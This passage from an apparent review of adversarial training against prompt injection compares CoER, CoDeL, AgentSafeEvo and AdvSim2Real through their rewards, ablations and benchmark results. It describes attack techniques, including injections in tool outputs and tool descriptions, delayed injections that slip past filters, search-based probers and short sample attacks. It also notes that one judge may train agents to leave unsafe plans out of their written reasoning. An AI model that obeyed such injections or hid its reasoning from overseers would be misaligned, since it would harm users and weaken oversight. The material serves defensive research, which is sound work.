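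The attacker first learns to imitate 3,995 successful attacks by two larger models. Both players then train by reinforcement learning, and each attacked episode uses one of four pairings.

| Share of episodes | Attacker | Defender | Who learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Current | Current | Both |
| 25% | Past | Current | Defender |
| 25% | Current | Past | Attacker |
| 10% | Fixed template | Current | Defender |

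Each role's pool has four places. A new checkpoint gets a trial place until it has at least 32 scored episodes in every domain. After that, its chance of staying depends on its average reward. CoER's pool therefore favours strong attackers, while ARLAS picks from all past attackers with equal odds. However, an attacker whose tricks have stopped working is likely to lose its place in CoER's pool, and the agent may then forget how to resist those tricks.

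Programs check whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent finished the task. The defender earns 1 for finishing safely, −0.2 for failing safely and −1 whenever the attack succeeds, even if it also finishes the task. Unlike ARLAS, CoER penalises a successful attack more than an ordinary failure, so the agent has a reason to resist even when it has no chance of finishing. Its average reward is

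1.2 × (share of tasks completed safely) − 0.8 × ASR − 0.2

An agent that did nothing would score −0.2. The original model's test results work out at about −0.06, so giving up doesn't pay.

CoER uses PPO. In a side experiment that trained only the defender against fixed templates, GRPO took seven to eight times as long per step as PPO. The GRPO agent safely completed 36.9% of tasks under adaptive attack, compared with 46.7% for the PPO agent and 39.6% for the untrained model. However, the GRPO agent had trained for only 50 steps and the PPO agent for 240.

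### What imitation adds to reinforcement learning

After reinforcement learning, the saved attackers attack two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on the training tasks. Programs keep only the runs in which the model finished the task, the attack failed, and there were no tool errors or excessive repetition. This leaves 4,907 demonstrations, to which Zhang and colleagues add 853 successful runs with no injection. The defender then learns to imitate every action the stronger models took, so it gets a safe example at each step instead of only a reward at the end for how the episode turned out.

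The table gives percentages averaged over three test runs. The first two result columns show results for adaptive attacks by a frozen attacker from CoER's own training.

| Defender | ASR | Completed safely | Completed when not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.3 | 39.6 | 77.9 |
| Trained alone on fixed templates | 31.0 | 46.7 | 75.6 |
| Self-play without past opponents | 28.1 | 52.9 | 80.0 |
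| Self-play with past opponents | 25.8 | 54.8 | 79.2 |
| Full CoER, after imitation | 0.2 | 76.2 | 80.5 |

Self-play with past opponents prevented a little over a third of the successful attacks, and imitation prevented nearly all the rest. But only 0.4% of these attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, so the defender was copying a model that could already resist them. To separate the effects, Zhang and colleagues varied the defender's starting point and the attacks in the demonstrations, keeping the teachers and the number of demonstrations the same.

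| Defender before imitation | Attacks in the demonstrations | ASR | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Fixed | 15.0 | 59.0 |
| Original model | From trained attackers | 6.0 | 67.0 |
| After self-play | Fixed | 9.0 | 65.0 |
| After self-play | From trained attackers | 0.3 | 75.4 |

The first row uses no self-play, yet its ASR is well below the 25.8% that self-play achieved without imitation. Good teachers therefore helped more than any other single component. Self-play still helped by giving the defender a better start and the teachers harder attacks to face.

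### CoER against outside attackers

The attacker in those tests came from the same training run as the attackers used for the demonstrations. Two other benchmarks supply attacks from outside that run. InjecAgent has a basic version and one that adds a fixed prefix telling the agent to override its instructions. *AgentLAB* (2026) tests agents against attacks that develop over many steps. In this test, GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks and could revise each failed attack once. Its attacks pursued types of goal that CoER had not trained on. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

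| Test | Original model | After self-play | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, basic | 7.5 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| InjecAgent, with prefix | 22.7 | 17.4 | 2.0 |
| AgentLAB, GPT-5.4 as attacker | 37.4 | 15.8 | 14.1 |

Imitation stopped nearly all of InjecAgent's fixed attacks. It hardly changed how often GPT-5.4's attacks succeeded, although safe completions in that test rose from 70.4% to 77.1%. Almost all the improvement in resistance to GPT-5.4 came from self-play. The defender's familiarity with CoER's own attackers seems to explain a good deal of the 0.2% result in the main test.

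Zhang and colleagues also gave four saved attackers two attempts each at every test case. At least one of the eight attempts succeeded in 5.0% of cases. They then froze the defender and resumed training an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate never exceeded 0.6%, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the attacker started at 0.36% and so had almost no successes to learn from. An attacker built on another model might do better.

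None of these tests puts the agent in an entirely new environment. AgentLAB shares tools and tasks with AgentDojo, and InjecAgent supplies prepared tool outputs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested other agent frameworks. They tested MAGIC's chat-trained defender as an agent, and it completed only 25% of tasks even without an attack. They didn't test the model MAGIC started from, so the low completion rate could come from MAGIC's training or from the original model's weakness with tools.

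The self-play stage used 56 GPUs, 40 of them just to generate episodes. Zhang and colleagues do not report how long the full training took.

### CoDeL's search for late-noticed attacks

CoDeL's attacker, the prober, is GLM-5.2 directed by Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its attempts on branches that have worked well but keeps trying neglected ones. Each task has its own tree with three levels: the step at which the injection appears, the general method and the exact text. The search starts from 20 hand-written patterns. GLM-5.2 then proposes new methods, combines successful attacks and rewrites existing ones, much like an evolutionary algorithm. In each round, the prober tries 15 attacks per task on the current agent, and the tree carries over to the next round.

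The search chooses the branch with the highest value of

(success rate × average latency) + 1.414 × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of attempts on that branch and N the number on its parent. Latency is the number of steps between the injection's appearance and the agent's first action on the attacker's behalf, divided by the length of the run. (If the run on the same task without an attack is longer, the search uses that length instead.) A language model identifies that first action by comparing the two runs. In ten-step runs, an attack that always works after one step gets 0.1 for the first term, while one that works half the time after four steps gets 0.2.

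An experiment in *CoDeL* explains this preference. *CoDeL* rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks so that the harmful action came after several ordinary-looking steps, without changing the attacker's goal or where the injection appeared. The attacks' success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.3% against the filter PIGuard, and from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta-SecAlign, a model fine-tuned to ignore instructions in tool outputs. Defences trained on direct attacks may learn to notice sudden changes of direction but miss gradual ones.

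### Training the CoDeL agent step by step

The defender is Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B with a LoRA adapter. Training updates only the adapter, which limits how much the model forgets. In the first round, the defender imitates successful runs and corrected versions of hijacked ones. In later rounds, training replays an episode up to the injection, samples eight possible next steps and updates the adapter with GDPO. A quarter of the training comes from episodes without an attack.

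| Reward | Best outcome | Middle outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Resists the injection: +2 | Unclear: −0.5 | Obeys it: −8 |
| Task progress | Advances the task: +1.2 | No progress: −0.15 | Wastes the step: −2.5 |
| Format | Correct: 0 | Key fields missing: −0.25 | Unreadable: −0.5 |

A step that resists the injection scores 3.2 in total if it also advances the task, but −0.5 if it wastes the turn, which discourages over-refusal. Unlike in ARLAS, each step gets its own score, so one bad action doesn't penalize the harmless steps before it.

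The developers set the reward for obeying an attack at −8 because they calculated that the agent should then decline once it thinks an attack is more than 27% likely. I doubt the number has this effect, because GDPO rescales each reward within the group of eight. If six steps resist and two obey, the rescaled safety scores are the same whether the penalty for obeying is 8 points or 1. The size of the penalty matters only when the group also contains unclear steps. The rescaling does not cancel a separate weighting for latency, which makes updates from the attacks noticed latest up to 2.5 times as strong.

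### CoDeL's results and ablations

CoDeL's developers compared it with nine defences, including filters, run-time checks and fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned models include SecOPD and RETA, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. RETA trains an attacker by reinforcement learning against a frozen agent, and trains the defender only afterwards. The table gives AgentDojo results for Qwen2.5-7B in percent. The last column counts a task only if the agent completed it and avoided the injected action.

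| Defence | ASR | Completed when not attacked | Completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 63.2 | 43.2 |
| RETA | 11.9 | 61.8 | 51.7 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 6.8 | 45.6 | 60.2 |
| SecOPD | 4.6 | 27.3 | 34.3 |
| CoDeL | 4.2 | 77.9 | 83.1 |

CoDeL's main advantage is that its agent stays useful. With Llama, 5.1% of attacks succeeded against CoDeL and 2.5% against Meta-SecAlign, but CoDeL completed 79.7% of tasks under attack, compared with 61.0% for Meta-SecAlign. A language model simulated the tools and judged the outcomes, so these figures aren't comparable with those from AgentDojo's own programs. When the developers checked the judge against human labels, it had counted 2 of 40 failed attacks as successes, so gaps as small as the one between CoDeL and SecOPD are weak evidence of a real difference.

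The next table shows what happened when the developers changed one part of CoDeL.

| Version | ASR | Completed when not attacked | Completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CoDeL | 4.2 | 77.9 | 83.1 |
| Imitation only | 14.4 | 45.6 | 41.9 |
| GRPO instead of GDPO | 11.0 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Fixed attacks instead of search | 9.7 | 70.4 | 76.2 |
| Search ignores latency | 7.0 | 75.2 | 80.6 |
| No safety reward | 23.7 | 64.7 | 40.7 |
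| No progress reward | 11.9 | 57.4 | 49.2 |

Training against fixed attacks more than doubled the attack success rate, even though the agent had learned to resist them all by the end. The safety reward mattered most for resisting attacks, and removing the progress reward made the agent much less useful.

A full run took about 14 hours on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, or 112 GPU-hours. The roughly 2,000 calls to GLM-5.2 cost about $20.

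The developers trained separate agents for InjecAgent and a third benchmark, so CoDeL's good results there don't measure transfer. To test transfer, they gave the AgentDojo-trained agent three new sets of attacks. In AutoDojo, where a language model revises its injections against the defence, 8.1% succeeded against CoDeL and 18.9% against Meta-SecAlign. On ASPI, the figures were 12.4% and 17.5%. *CoDeL* describes ASPI as adaptive too, but in *ASPI*, Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) kept the attack content fixed and changed how it reached the agent. They removed a detail from the user's request, so that the agent had to ask for it, and put the injection in the reply, so ASPI tests an unfamiliar route. CoDeL also had the lowest attack success rate on LatentDojo, a set of 132 attacks that its own prober had found against a frozen agent, which probably favours an agent trained against that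 prober. All three sets use AgentDojo's tasks and tools, so CoDeL's robustness in a new environment is unknown.

### Does the attacker need reinforcement learning?

CoDeL's results suggest that the attacker's weights don't need to be trained, at least when the defender is a small model. The prober, GLM-5.2, raised its success rate against a frozen agent from 27% to 66% without any change to the prober's weights. Ma and colleagues also found that AutoDojo's prompted model beat two attackers trained by reinforcement learning against most defences, with the same number of test runs.

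Reinforcement learning can make attacks less varied. In a pilot experiment by He and colleagues, an attacker trained with GRPO converged on two templates. An agent trained on its attacks became more vulnerable to an unfamiliar kind of attack, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. RETA therefore rewards its attacker for variety as well as success.

Training does make an attacker stronger, though. When the original model reached an injection, CoER's untrained attacker succeeded 39% of the time. This rose to 50% after imitation and 66% after reinforcement learning. *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (Li and Song, 2025) combined a trained attacker with tree search to defend chat models. Freezing the attacker raised the ASR against the finished defender by 12.8%, and replacing the search with random rewriting raised it by 20.7%.

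No experiment has compared a searching attacker with a trained one by training the same agent against each, with everything else equal. The choice may depend on which models a developer has. CoDeL's search relies on GLM-5.2, a much stronger model than the agents it attacks, while CoER trains a model of the agent's own size to be a capable attacker. A developer defending its best model has no stronger one to use, so it may have more reason to train its attacker.

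## AgentSafeEvo: an attacker that writes whole tasks

In ARLAS, CoER and CoDeL, the attacker inserts text into a task that somebody else designed. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, October 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also developed MAGIC, has the attacker write the whole task: the user's request, the tool descriptions and the text that the tools return. The defender can therefore practise with thousands of different tools without anyone building an environment for them, but it practises only in situations that a language model made up.

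The attacks fall into six categories, which the hotel agent can illustrate.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user's request contains an extra instruction to send the booking details to a stranger |
| Indirect prompt injection | A guest review tells the agent to forward the user's email |
| Tool-description injection | The description of a price-checking tool presents its result as permission to pay |
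| Misinformation | An outdated web page gives the wrong bank account for the deposit, and the agent pays without checking |
| Harmful tool execution | The user asks the agent to book rooms with stolen card numbers |
| User-query jailbreak | The user falsely claims to be the hotel's manager and urgently demands the guest list |

An agent that has only learned to ignore planted instructions could still fall for the misinformation, because the outdated page contains no instruction. In the last two categories the user is the adversary, as in AgentHarm, and the agent should refuse the request.

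*ToolHazard* (2026) also generates environments and user tasks, but a separate simulator writes the tasks and the attacker can only poison the environment. In AgentSafeEvo, the request, the tools and the attack can change together as the attacker learns.

### Teaching a model to write tasks

Writing a usable task is harder than writing an injection. The user's request has to contain enough information for the first tool call, each reply has to supply what the next call needs, and the attack has to fit somewhere in this sequence. Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B for both roles. The model could not write such tasks reliably, so they first fine-tuned the attacker on examples.

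The examples come from *TOUCAN* (Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of 1.5 million records of agents using tools. Xu and colleagues had language models write tasks for 495 real tool servers and ran the tools to get genuine replies. The servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting agents to tools. AgentSafeEvo uses a sample of about 20,000 of these tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview turned half of them into attacks and added an explanation of how it had constructed each one. The other half were harmless.

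The developers prepared 12,000 seeds for the game, half harmful and half harmless. Each seed gives the attacker a scenario, an intent and a set of tool definitions. The attacker turns a harmful seed into an attack and may alter the tools' descriptions. It turns a harmless seed into an ordinary task and is supposed to leave the descriptions unchanged. The attacker also writes sample tool calls and the replies to them, so no real tool runs during training.

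### Scoring safety and usefulness

The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, reads each full rollout and decides whether the agent behaved safely and whether it completed all the legitimate parts of the request. Each of the two verdicts is worth +1 or −1, and the defender's reward is their sum.

| Outcome | Safety | Utility | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, and finishes the legitimate work | +1 | +1 | +2 |
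| Safe, but leaves legitimate work undone | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Unsafe, but finishes the legitimate work | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Unsafe, and leaves legitimate work undone | −1 | −1 | −2 |

If the whole request is harmful, a safe refusal earns +2.

When the two rewards are simply added, an agent that obeys an injection and then finishes the user's task scores the same as one that refuses to do anything. If a group's rollouts are split evenly between these two behaviours, every reward is 0 and the defender learns nothing from the group. CoER avoids this by penalising a successful attack more heavily than a safe failure.

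The judge also reads the agent's written reasoning, and it counts a plan to obey the attack as unsafe even if the tool call fails or the agent later changes course. This gives the agent a reason to avoid such plans but also to leave them out of its written reasoning, and the tests do not distinguish between the two.

### Two levels of comparison

Each training step uses GRPO at two levels:

1. The attacker writes five tasks from each of 64 seeds.
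2. The defender attempts each task eight times, and the judge scores every attempt.
3. The defender's update compares the eight attempts at the same task.
4. The attacker's update compares the five tasks from the same seed. The reward for a task is the negative of the defender's average reward on it.

One step therefore involves 64 × 5 = 320 tasks and 320 × 8 = 2,560 defender rollouts, compared with 2,048 in ARLAS and 256 in MAGIC. Over the full 120 steps, the defender produces 307,200 rollouts, and the judge reads them all. Each role trained on four GPUs.

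The same rollouts train both players. Averaging over eight attempts gives the attacker a steadier measure of each task than MAGIC's attacker gets from a single answer. Unlike in ARLAS, the two players update together and train only against each other's latest version.

The rewards include no check that a task can be completed. Wang and colleagues include a KL penalty in their formula but set its coefficient to zero, so the attacker is free to drift from the well-formed tasks it learned to write in the warm-up. It could lower the defender's utility score just by describing a job that can't be done with the available tools.

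### Giving less weight to hopeless tasks

The attacker gets its highest reward, +2, when all eight attempts at a task are unsafe and leave the work undone. The defender's eight rewards are then equal, so it learns nothing from them. The attacker's reward therefore encourages it to write tasks that are useless for training. The defender would learn more from a task it sometimes handles well, but the attacker would get a lower reward for writing one.

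Earlier work on reasoning models measures how much a model can learn from a task. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) defines a question's learnability as p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. Learnability is highest when p is 50% and zero for questions that the model always or never solves. *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025) extends this measure to graded rewards by using their variance within a GRPO group, and keeps only the tasks with the highest variance.

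AgentSafeEvo keeps every task but changes how much it counts. The weight of task i is

wᵢ = 1 + λ · (σᵢ − σ̄) / max|σ − σ̄|

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the defender's rewards on that task, σ̄ is the mean of these standard deviations over all tasks from the same seed, and the denominator is the largest distance of any of them from that mean. Training multiplies both players' advantages by this weight. With λ at 0.5, the weights lie between 0.5 and 1.5 and average 1.

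Suppose a seed has four tasks, A to D. The defender always scores −2 on A. On B and C it nearly always scores +2 and otherwise scores 0. On D it scores −2 half the time and 0 the other half. The reward spreads (standard deviations) are then 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and the largest distance from it is 0.5, so the weights are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5. The table shows how these weights change the attacker's update.

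| Task | Spread | Attacker's reward | Attacker's advantage | Weight | Weighted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.0 | +1.27 | 0.5 | +0.63 |
| B | 0.5 | −1.9 | −0.98 | 1 | −0.98 |
| C | 0.5 | −1.9 | −0.98 | 1 | −0.98 |
| D | 1 | 1.0 | +0.69 | 1.5 | +1.03 |

Without weights, the update reinforces the hopeless task A almost twice as strongly as D. Adding the weights makes it reinforce D more strongly, but A still has a positive advantage, so the attacker still becomes more likely to write tasks like it. AdvSim2Real instead builds a preference for half-solved tasks into the attacker's reward. The weights don't change the defender's update on task A, where the defender's advantages are already zero. On the other tasks, they restore some of the difference in scale that GRPO removes when it divides by the standard deviation.

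The formula can exaggerate small differences because it compares each spread only with the others from the same seed. Suppose the defender attempts each of five tasks eight times. It scores +2 on four attempts at each of the first four tasks and on three attempts at the fifth, and 0 on every other attempt. The spreads are then 1 for the first four tasks and 0.97 for the fifth. The fifth task gets the minimum weight of 0.5, although it is about as instructive as the others.

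The judge can also distort the weights. *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* uses variance only on deterministic tasks, where differences in reward reflect differences in what the model did. If AgentSafeEvo's judge gives inconsistent verdicts on an ambiguous task, the inconsistency also increases the spread, and the task gains weight because it is hard to judge.

### Results against a fixed attacker

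Wang and colleagues compared AgentSafeEvo with static adversarial training, in which the fine-tuned attacker keeps writing new tasks but no longer learns. They tested safety on AgentDojo, AgentHarm, *Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) and *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Agent-SafetyBench covers 2,000 situations where an agent might act unsafely, and MSB tests agents against attacks through malicious MCP tools and poisoned files.

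MSB also reports net resilient performance (NRP), the share of tasks completed under attack multiplied by (1 − ASR). The last three rows of the table show general ability. BFCL-V3 tests whether the agent calls the right functions, ALFWorld has household tasks in a text-based world, and ToolHop consists of questions that require using several tools in sequence. All figures are percentages except the AgentHarm score, which runs from 0 to 100.

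| Measure | Original Qwen3-8B | Static training | AgentSafeEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, ASR | 49.1 | 31.0 | 17.8 |
| AgentHarm, harm score | 50.4 | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| MSB, ASR | 60.4 | 38.6 | 31.3 |
| MSB, NRP | 28.1 | 40.6 | 46.0 |
| AgentDojo, ASR | 22.2 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| AgentDojo, completed under attack | 53.6 | 61.4 | 66.5 |
| BFCL-V3 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 66.0 |
| ALFWorld | 30.3 | 30.9 | 43.7 |
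| ToolHop | 21.8 | 39.4 | 48.0 |

The benefit of the learning attacker depends on the type of threat. Static training achieved 46% of AgentSafeEvo's improvement on AgentHarm, 58% on Agent-SafetyBench, 75% on MSB and 97% on AgentDojo. AgentDojo is the only one of the four devoted to indirect prompt injection, and there the two methods differ by about 3 successful attacks in 629. AgentSafeEvo has a clearer advantage on AgentDojo in how many tasks its agent completed under attack.

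Two defences that involve no training were much less effective. Spotlighting, which puts markers around tool outputs and tells the agent not to obey anything inside them, reduced the AgentDojo rate only to 19.3%. The filter Prompt Guard 2 reduced it to 16.4%, but also lowered task completion to 47.4% because it deletes suspicious outputs.

On MSB, the higher NRP comes entirely from resisting attacks. Dividing NRP by (1 − ASR) gives a completion rate of about 71% for the original model, 66% after static training and 67% for AgentSafeEvo. MSB counts a task as completed once the agent has called the required tools, even if its answer is wrong.

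The gains on ALFWorld and ToolHop are large for safety training. Half the seeds are harmless, and the attacker's reward also increases when the defender does badly on those, which encourages it to write harder ordinary tasks. But static training produced about two-thirds of the ToolHop gain, which suggests that much of that gain comes from practice with tools. The comparison did not include a run on harmless tasks alone, which would have shown whether the attacks contributed anything to general ability.

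### Removing the learning attacker and the weights

Unlike static training, the full system trains its attacker and weights the tasks. Wang and colleagues tested these two changes separately, and the results are again percentages.

| Version | Agent-SafetyBench ASR | MSB ASR | MSB NRP | ALFWorld | ToolHop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacker, no weights | 31.0 | 38.6 | 40.6 | 30.9 | 39.4 |
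| Learning attacker, no weights | 22.9 | 32.9 | 41.5 | 36.7 | 40.1 |
| Weights for the attacker only | 14.1 | 28.5 | 43.0 | 29.1 | 40.8 |
| Weights for the defender only | 15.5 | 34.9 | 41.9 | 34.3 | 40.6 |
| Weights for both (full system) | 17.8 | 31.3 | 46.0 | 43.7 | 48.0 |

Using a learning attacker without weights lowered the attack success rate by 8.1 points on Agent-SafetyBench and 5.7 on MSB. Weighting both players lowered it by a further 5.1 and 1.6 points, respectively. Without similar results for AgentHarm or AgentDojo, it is unclear which change produced the steep fall in the harm score.

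Weighting only the attacker gave the lowest ASR on both safety benchmarks, but the agent did slightly worse on ALFWorld than the original model. Weighting only the defender also gave a lower ASR than the full system on Agent-SafetyBench, though not on MSB, and it too reduced the agent's ability. A developer who looked only at attack success would therefore have picked a less useful agent.

According to the paper, using the same weights for both players helps because the attacker then learns to write the tasks that count most for the defender. That is plausible, but the effect is surprisingly large. On ToolHop, weighting either player alone added less than one point, while weighting both added eight. Each figure averages three runs, and the paper doesn't specify whether the developers trained the agent three times or only tested it three times. If they trained each version once, chance differences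 in training could explain part of the pattern.

### The final attacker against the final defender

Wang and colleagues also saved attackers and defenders at several stages and tested every pairing on 100 seeds held out from training. The attacker's success rate against the original model rose from 55.8% after the warm-up to 92.6% at the end. The final attacker succeeded 49.8% of the time against the final defender.

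Later defenders did better against every attacker, including the early ones, so the agent showed no sign of the cyclic learning that ARLAS's population is meant to prevent, even though AgentSafeEvo keeps no earlier attackers. The constant supply of new seeds may have provided enough variety, or 120 steps may have been too few for forgetting to appear.

A success rate of 49.8% doesn't mean that half of all real prompt injections would work. This attacker can rewrite the request, the tool descriptions and the replies at once, while a person posting a hotel review controls only the review. The training judge's definition of "unsafe" also includes unsupported diagnoses and other unsupported high-stakes conclusions, which an agent could give without being hijacked.

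The attacker had learned more than the weaknesses of Qwen3-8B, since its success rate was also higher than the warm-up attacker's against four models it had not trained on. The rate rose from 43.7% to 80.7% against Llama 3.3 70B and from 12.3% to 22.5% against GPT-5. The defender had no comparable test, because the only opponent that learned to attack it was the one it had trained with. Training a new attacker against the finished defender would have tested its robustness better.

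### How new the test environments are

AgentSafeEvo has broader evidence of transfer to new environments than the systems in earlier sections, because none of its training tasks came from the four safety benchmarks. But some of these benchmarks are closer to the training data than others.

Agent-SafetyBench is probably the most varied benchmark. Its 349 simulated environments include many that do not exist in reality, such as one for cloning minds. Most of its tool-use cases contain no explicit jailbreak, so "attack success rate" here means the share of cases in which the agent behaved unsafely. Some cases test whether the agent acts before it has the necessary information, such as by emailing "John" when the user knows several Johns. During AgentSafeEvo training, the agent was instructed never to ask the user for clarification, so better results on this benchmark suggest that it learned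 more than a narrow response to injections. However, a language model scores the cases. The one that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned for this agreed with human labels 91.5% of the time.

MSB provides a more realistic test because its tools actually run, and programs check the resulting files and other effects. But some of the tools may not be new to the agent. MSB took its harmless tools from the most popular ones on Smithery, an online directory of MCP servers that also supplied *TOUCAN*. Both MSB and *TOUCAN* include a server for searching the medical database PubMed. Results also depend heavily on the setup. Zhang and colleagues measured an ASR of 47.2% for the original Qwen3 8B, compared with 60.4% in the AgentSafeEvo tests. That gap is larger than the difference between static training and AgentSafeEvo.

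AgentDojo's environments also differ from the training tasks, but as in the ARLAS test, low attack success rates there don't show how the defender would perform against an adaptive attacker.

AgentSafeEvo's largest improvement is on AgentHarm, but that result doesn't test for over-refusal. As Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) explain in *AgentHarm*, the harm score measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that refuses everything scores a perfect 0. The benchmark therefore pairs each harmful task with a harmless one. For example, it pairs ordering a fake passport with reporting a lost passport. AgentSafeEvo reports results only for the harmful tasks. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) found that every defence it tested on AgentHarm substantially increased refusals of the harmless tasks. AgentSafeEvo's good results on AgentDojo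 and ToolHop make it unlikely that the agent refuses everything, but few of those tasks resemble harmful requests.

The attacks in the tests are less new than the environments. The AgentSafeEvo paper cites Agent-SafetyBench, AgentHarm and AgentDojo when it defines its six threat categories, so the attacker practised threats much like those in the tests. MSB includes some less familiar attacks, such as a tool that requests information it doesn't need, but the paper reports only an average over all 12 attack types.

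Every version of the defender also started from the same model, Qwen3-8B, and learned from the same judge. The paper reports no check of that judge against human labels, although the tests that rely on programs or hand-written rules are some evidence that the defender did not just learn to score well with the judge. It is unclear whether an attacker this small could train a much stronger agent, but its 22.5% success rate against GPT-5 suggests that it would have at least some successful attacks to learn from.

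## AdvSim2Real: training in a simulated web, testing in a real browser

AgentSafeEvo's attacker generates tools and their replies, but training a web agent requires a site that responds to its actions. AdvSim2Real, which Hashmi and colleagues at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and Amazon presented in October 2026, uses a language model to simulate the site. When the agent fills in a field or presses a button, the model predicts the text of the next page. Other models can then generate new tasks and injections without anyone building a website.

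### A language model in place of the website

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of simulator a text world model. Given the current state and an action, it returns a description of the next state. The survey distinguishes simulators in which a language model predicts each new state from those in which the model writes a program to calculate it.

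AdvSim2Real's simulator is WebWorld-14B, whose weights stay fixed throughout. It reads the task and all the earlier pages and actions, then predicts the next page as an accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's contents and controls. Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), who describe the model in *WebWorld*, trained it on about 1.06 million examples, most of them from real websites. When GPT-4o scored how accurately the predicted pages showed the effects of actions, the WebWorld models averaged about 70%, close to Claude Opus 4.1. Xiao and colleagues warn that WebWorld's predictions tend to be too optimistic, showing the result the agent was trying to get.

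Agents can learn useful skills from simulators like this. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on 8,000 simulated runs raised its success rate on WebArena, a set of working replica websites, from 15.1% to 24.3%. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen2.5-7B agent with GRPO entirely in a simulator. It scored 68.3% on the shopping benchmark WebShop, compared with 66.1% for an agent trained on 80,000 real steps, but did worse than that agent on household tasks, with 71.0% compared with 79.8%. *DynaWeb* (2026) tested a simulator-trained agent on live websites, where it succeeded 38.7% of the time, compared with 32.6% for WebRL, an earlier method.

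The simulator needs enough information about the environment, though. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), ordinary simulator training lowered an agent's score on the tool-use benchmark Tool Decathlon from 32.4% to 31.5%. When the simulator also received detailed instructions about each environment and which faults to introduce, the score rose to 36.1%.

An alternative is to have a language model write working websites. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, but only 48.6% of the tasks on the raw sites could be completed. Automated checks and repairs raised this to 94.8%. A predicted website avoids that work, but the agent can end up training on its errors.

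### Stage 1: tasks the agent solves half the time

Hashmi and colleagues train a task writer, an attacker and an agent, each with its own LoRA adapter on Qwen3.5-4B. A fourth model, Qwen3.8-27B, is the judge, which reads each finished run and decides whether the agent completed the task.

The first stage has no attacks. The task writer and the agent take turns learning for three rounds:

1. The task writer proposes tasks, each consisting of a goal and a starting page. The agent attempts each one several times.
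2. Training rewards the task writer for tasks that the agent solved about half the time.
3. The updated task writer proposes a new set, and the agent attempts these tasks to show how difficult they are.
4. The agent makes fresh attempts at the new tasks and learns from them.

If the agent solves a share p of its attempts, the task writer's reward is

R = max(0, 1 − 2|p − ½| − λ · n/N)

where N is the number of valid proposals, n is the number with similar wording (including this one) and λ sets the size of the penalty for repetition. Before the penalty, a task solved in three of six attempts earns 1, and one solved in five of six earns 0.33. A task that the agent always or never solves earns nothing.

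The agent gets +1 for completing a task and −1 for failing. Its advantage is the usual GRPO advantage multiplied by a similar measure of difficulty:

A = max(0.1, 1 − 2|p − ½|) · (r − mean(r)) / std(r)

If the agent solves a task in five of six attempts in both step 3 and step 4, GRPO alone gives each success an advantage of +0.45 and each failure −2.24. The multiplier of 0.33 reduces these to +0.15 and −0.75. For a task solved in three of six attempts, the advantages stay at +1 and −1. The easier task now counts a quarter as much as the half-solved one, measured by the total size of the advantages, instead of three-quarters as much. This favors half-solved tasks more strongly than AgentSafeEvo does, where weights range only from 0.5 to 1.5.

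The update omits GRPO's probability ratio and clipping but keeps the KL penalty.

In one recorded run, the task writer was still far from its target after its first update. In the agent's first update, all six attempts earned the same reward in 178 of 300 groups, so the agent learned nothing from those groups. If the agent had solved every task half the time, this would have happened in only about 3% of groups. That round took almost 21 hours on two 96 GB GPUs. Hashmi and colleagues did not measure the compute required for the full training.

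### Stage 2: rewarding only success flips

In the second stage, the task writer stops learning and an attacker joins. The attacker tries to stop the agent from completing its task and can request one injection per run, on any page after the first. In one example, the injection is a notice with an instruction to press a forbidden "Reset all" button, and the original agent presses it.

If the attacker earned a reward whenever the agent failed, it would get credit for failures that had nothing to do with the injection. Hashmi and colleagues therefore reward only a success flip, where a run that had succeeded now fails. It works like this:

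1. The agent attempts new tasks without attacks, and training selects the tasks it solves at least half the time.
2. The agent attempts these again, and the system saves every run, including the pages and actions at each step.
3. The attacker reads the goal and the starting page. It writes an injection, chooses when to insert it and specifies some text that should then appear on the page. It can also name an action that it wants the agent to take.
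4. The system restores each saved run to the chosen step. WebWorld predicts the next page with the injection included, and the agent continues from there.

The attacker's reward is

R = Σ(c · b · v) / Σc − λ · (n − 1)/N

For each saved run, c is 1 if the original run succeeded, b is 1 if the new run failed, and v is 1 if the requested text appeared on the page. Otherwise each is 0. The last term penalises injections with similar wording.

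Suppose the system saved six runs of a task in which the agent updates a customer's address. After the second action, the attacker inserts a notice telling the agent to reset the form.

| Saved run | Without the notice | Notice appeared | With the notice | Success flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Succeeded | Yes | Failed | Yes |
| 2 | Succeeded | Yes | Failed | Yes |
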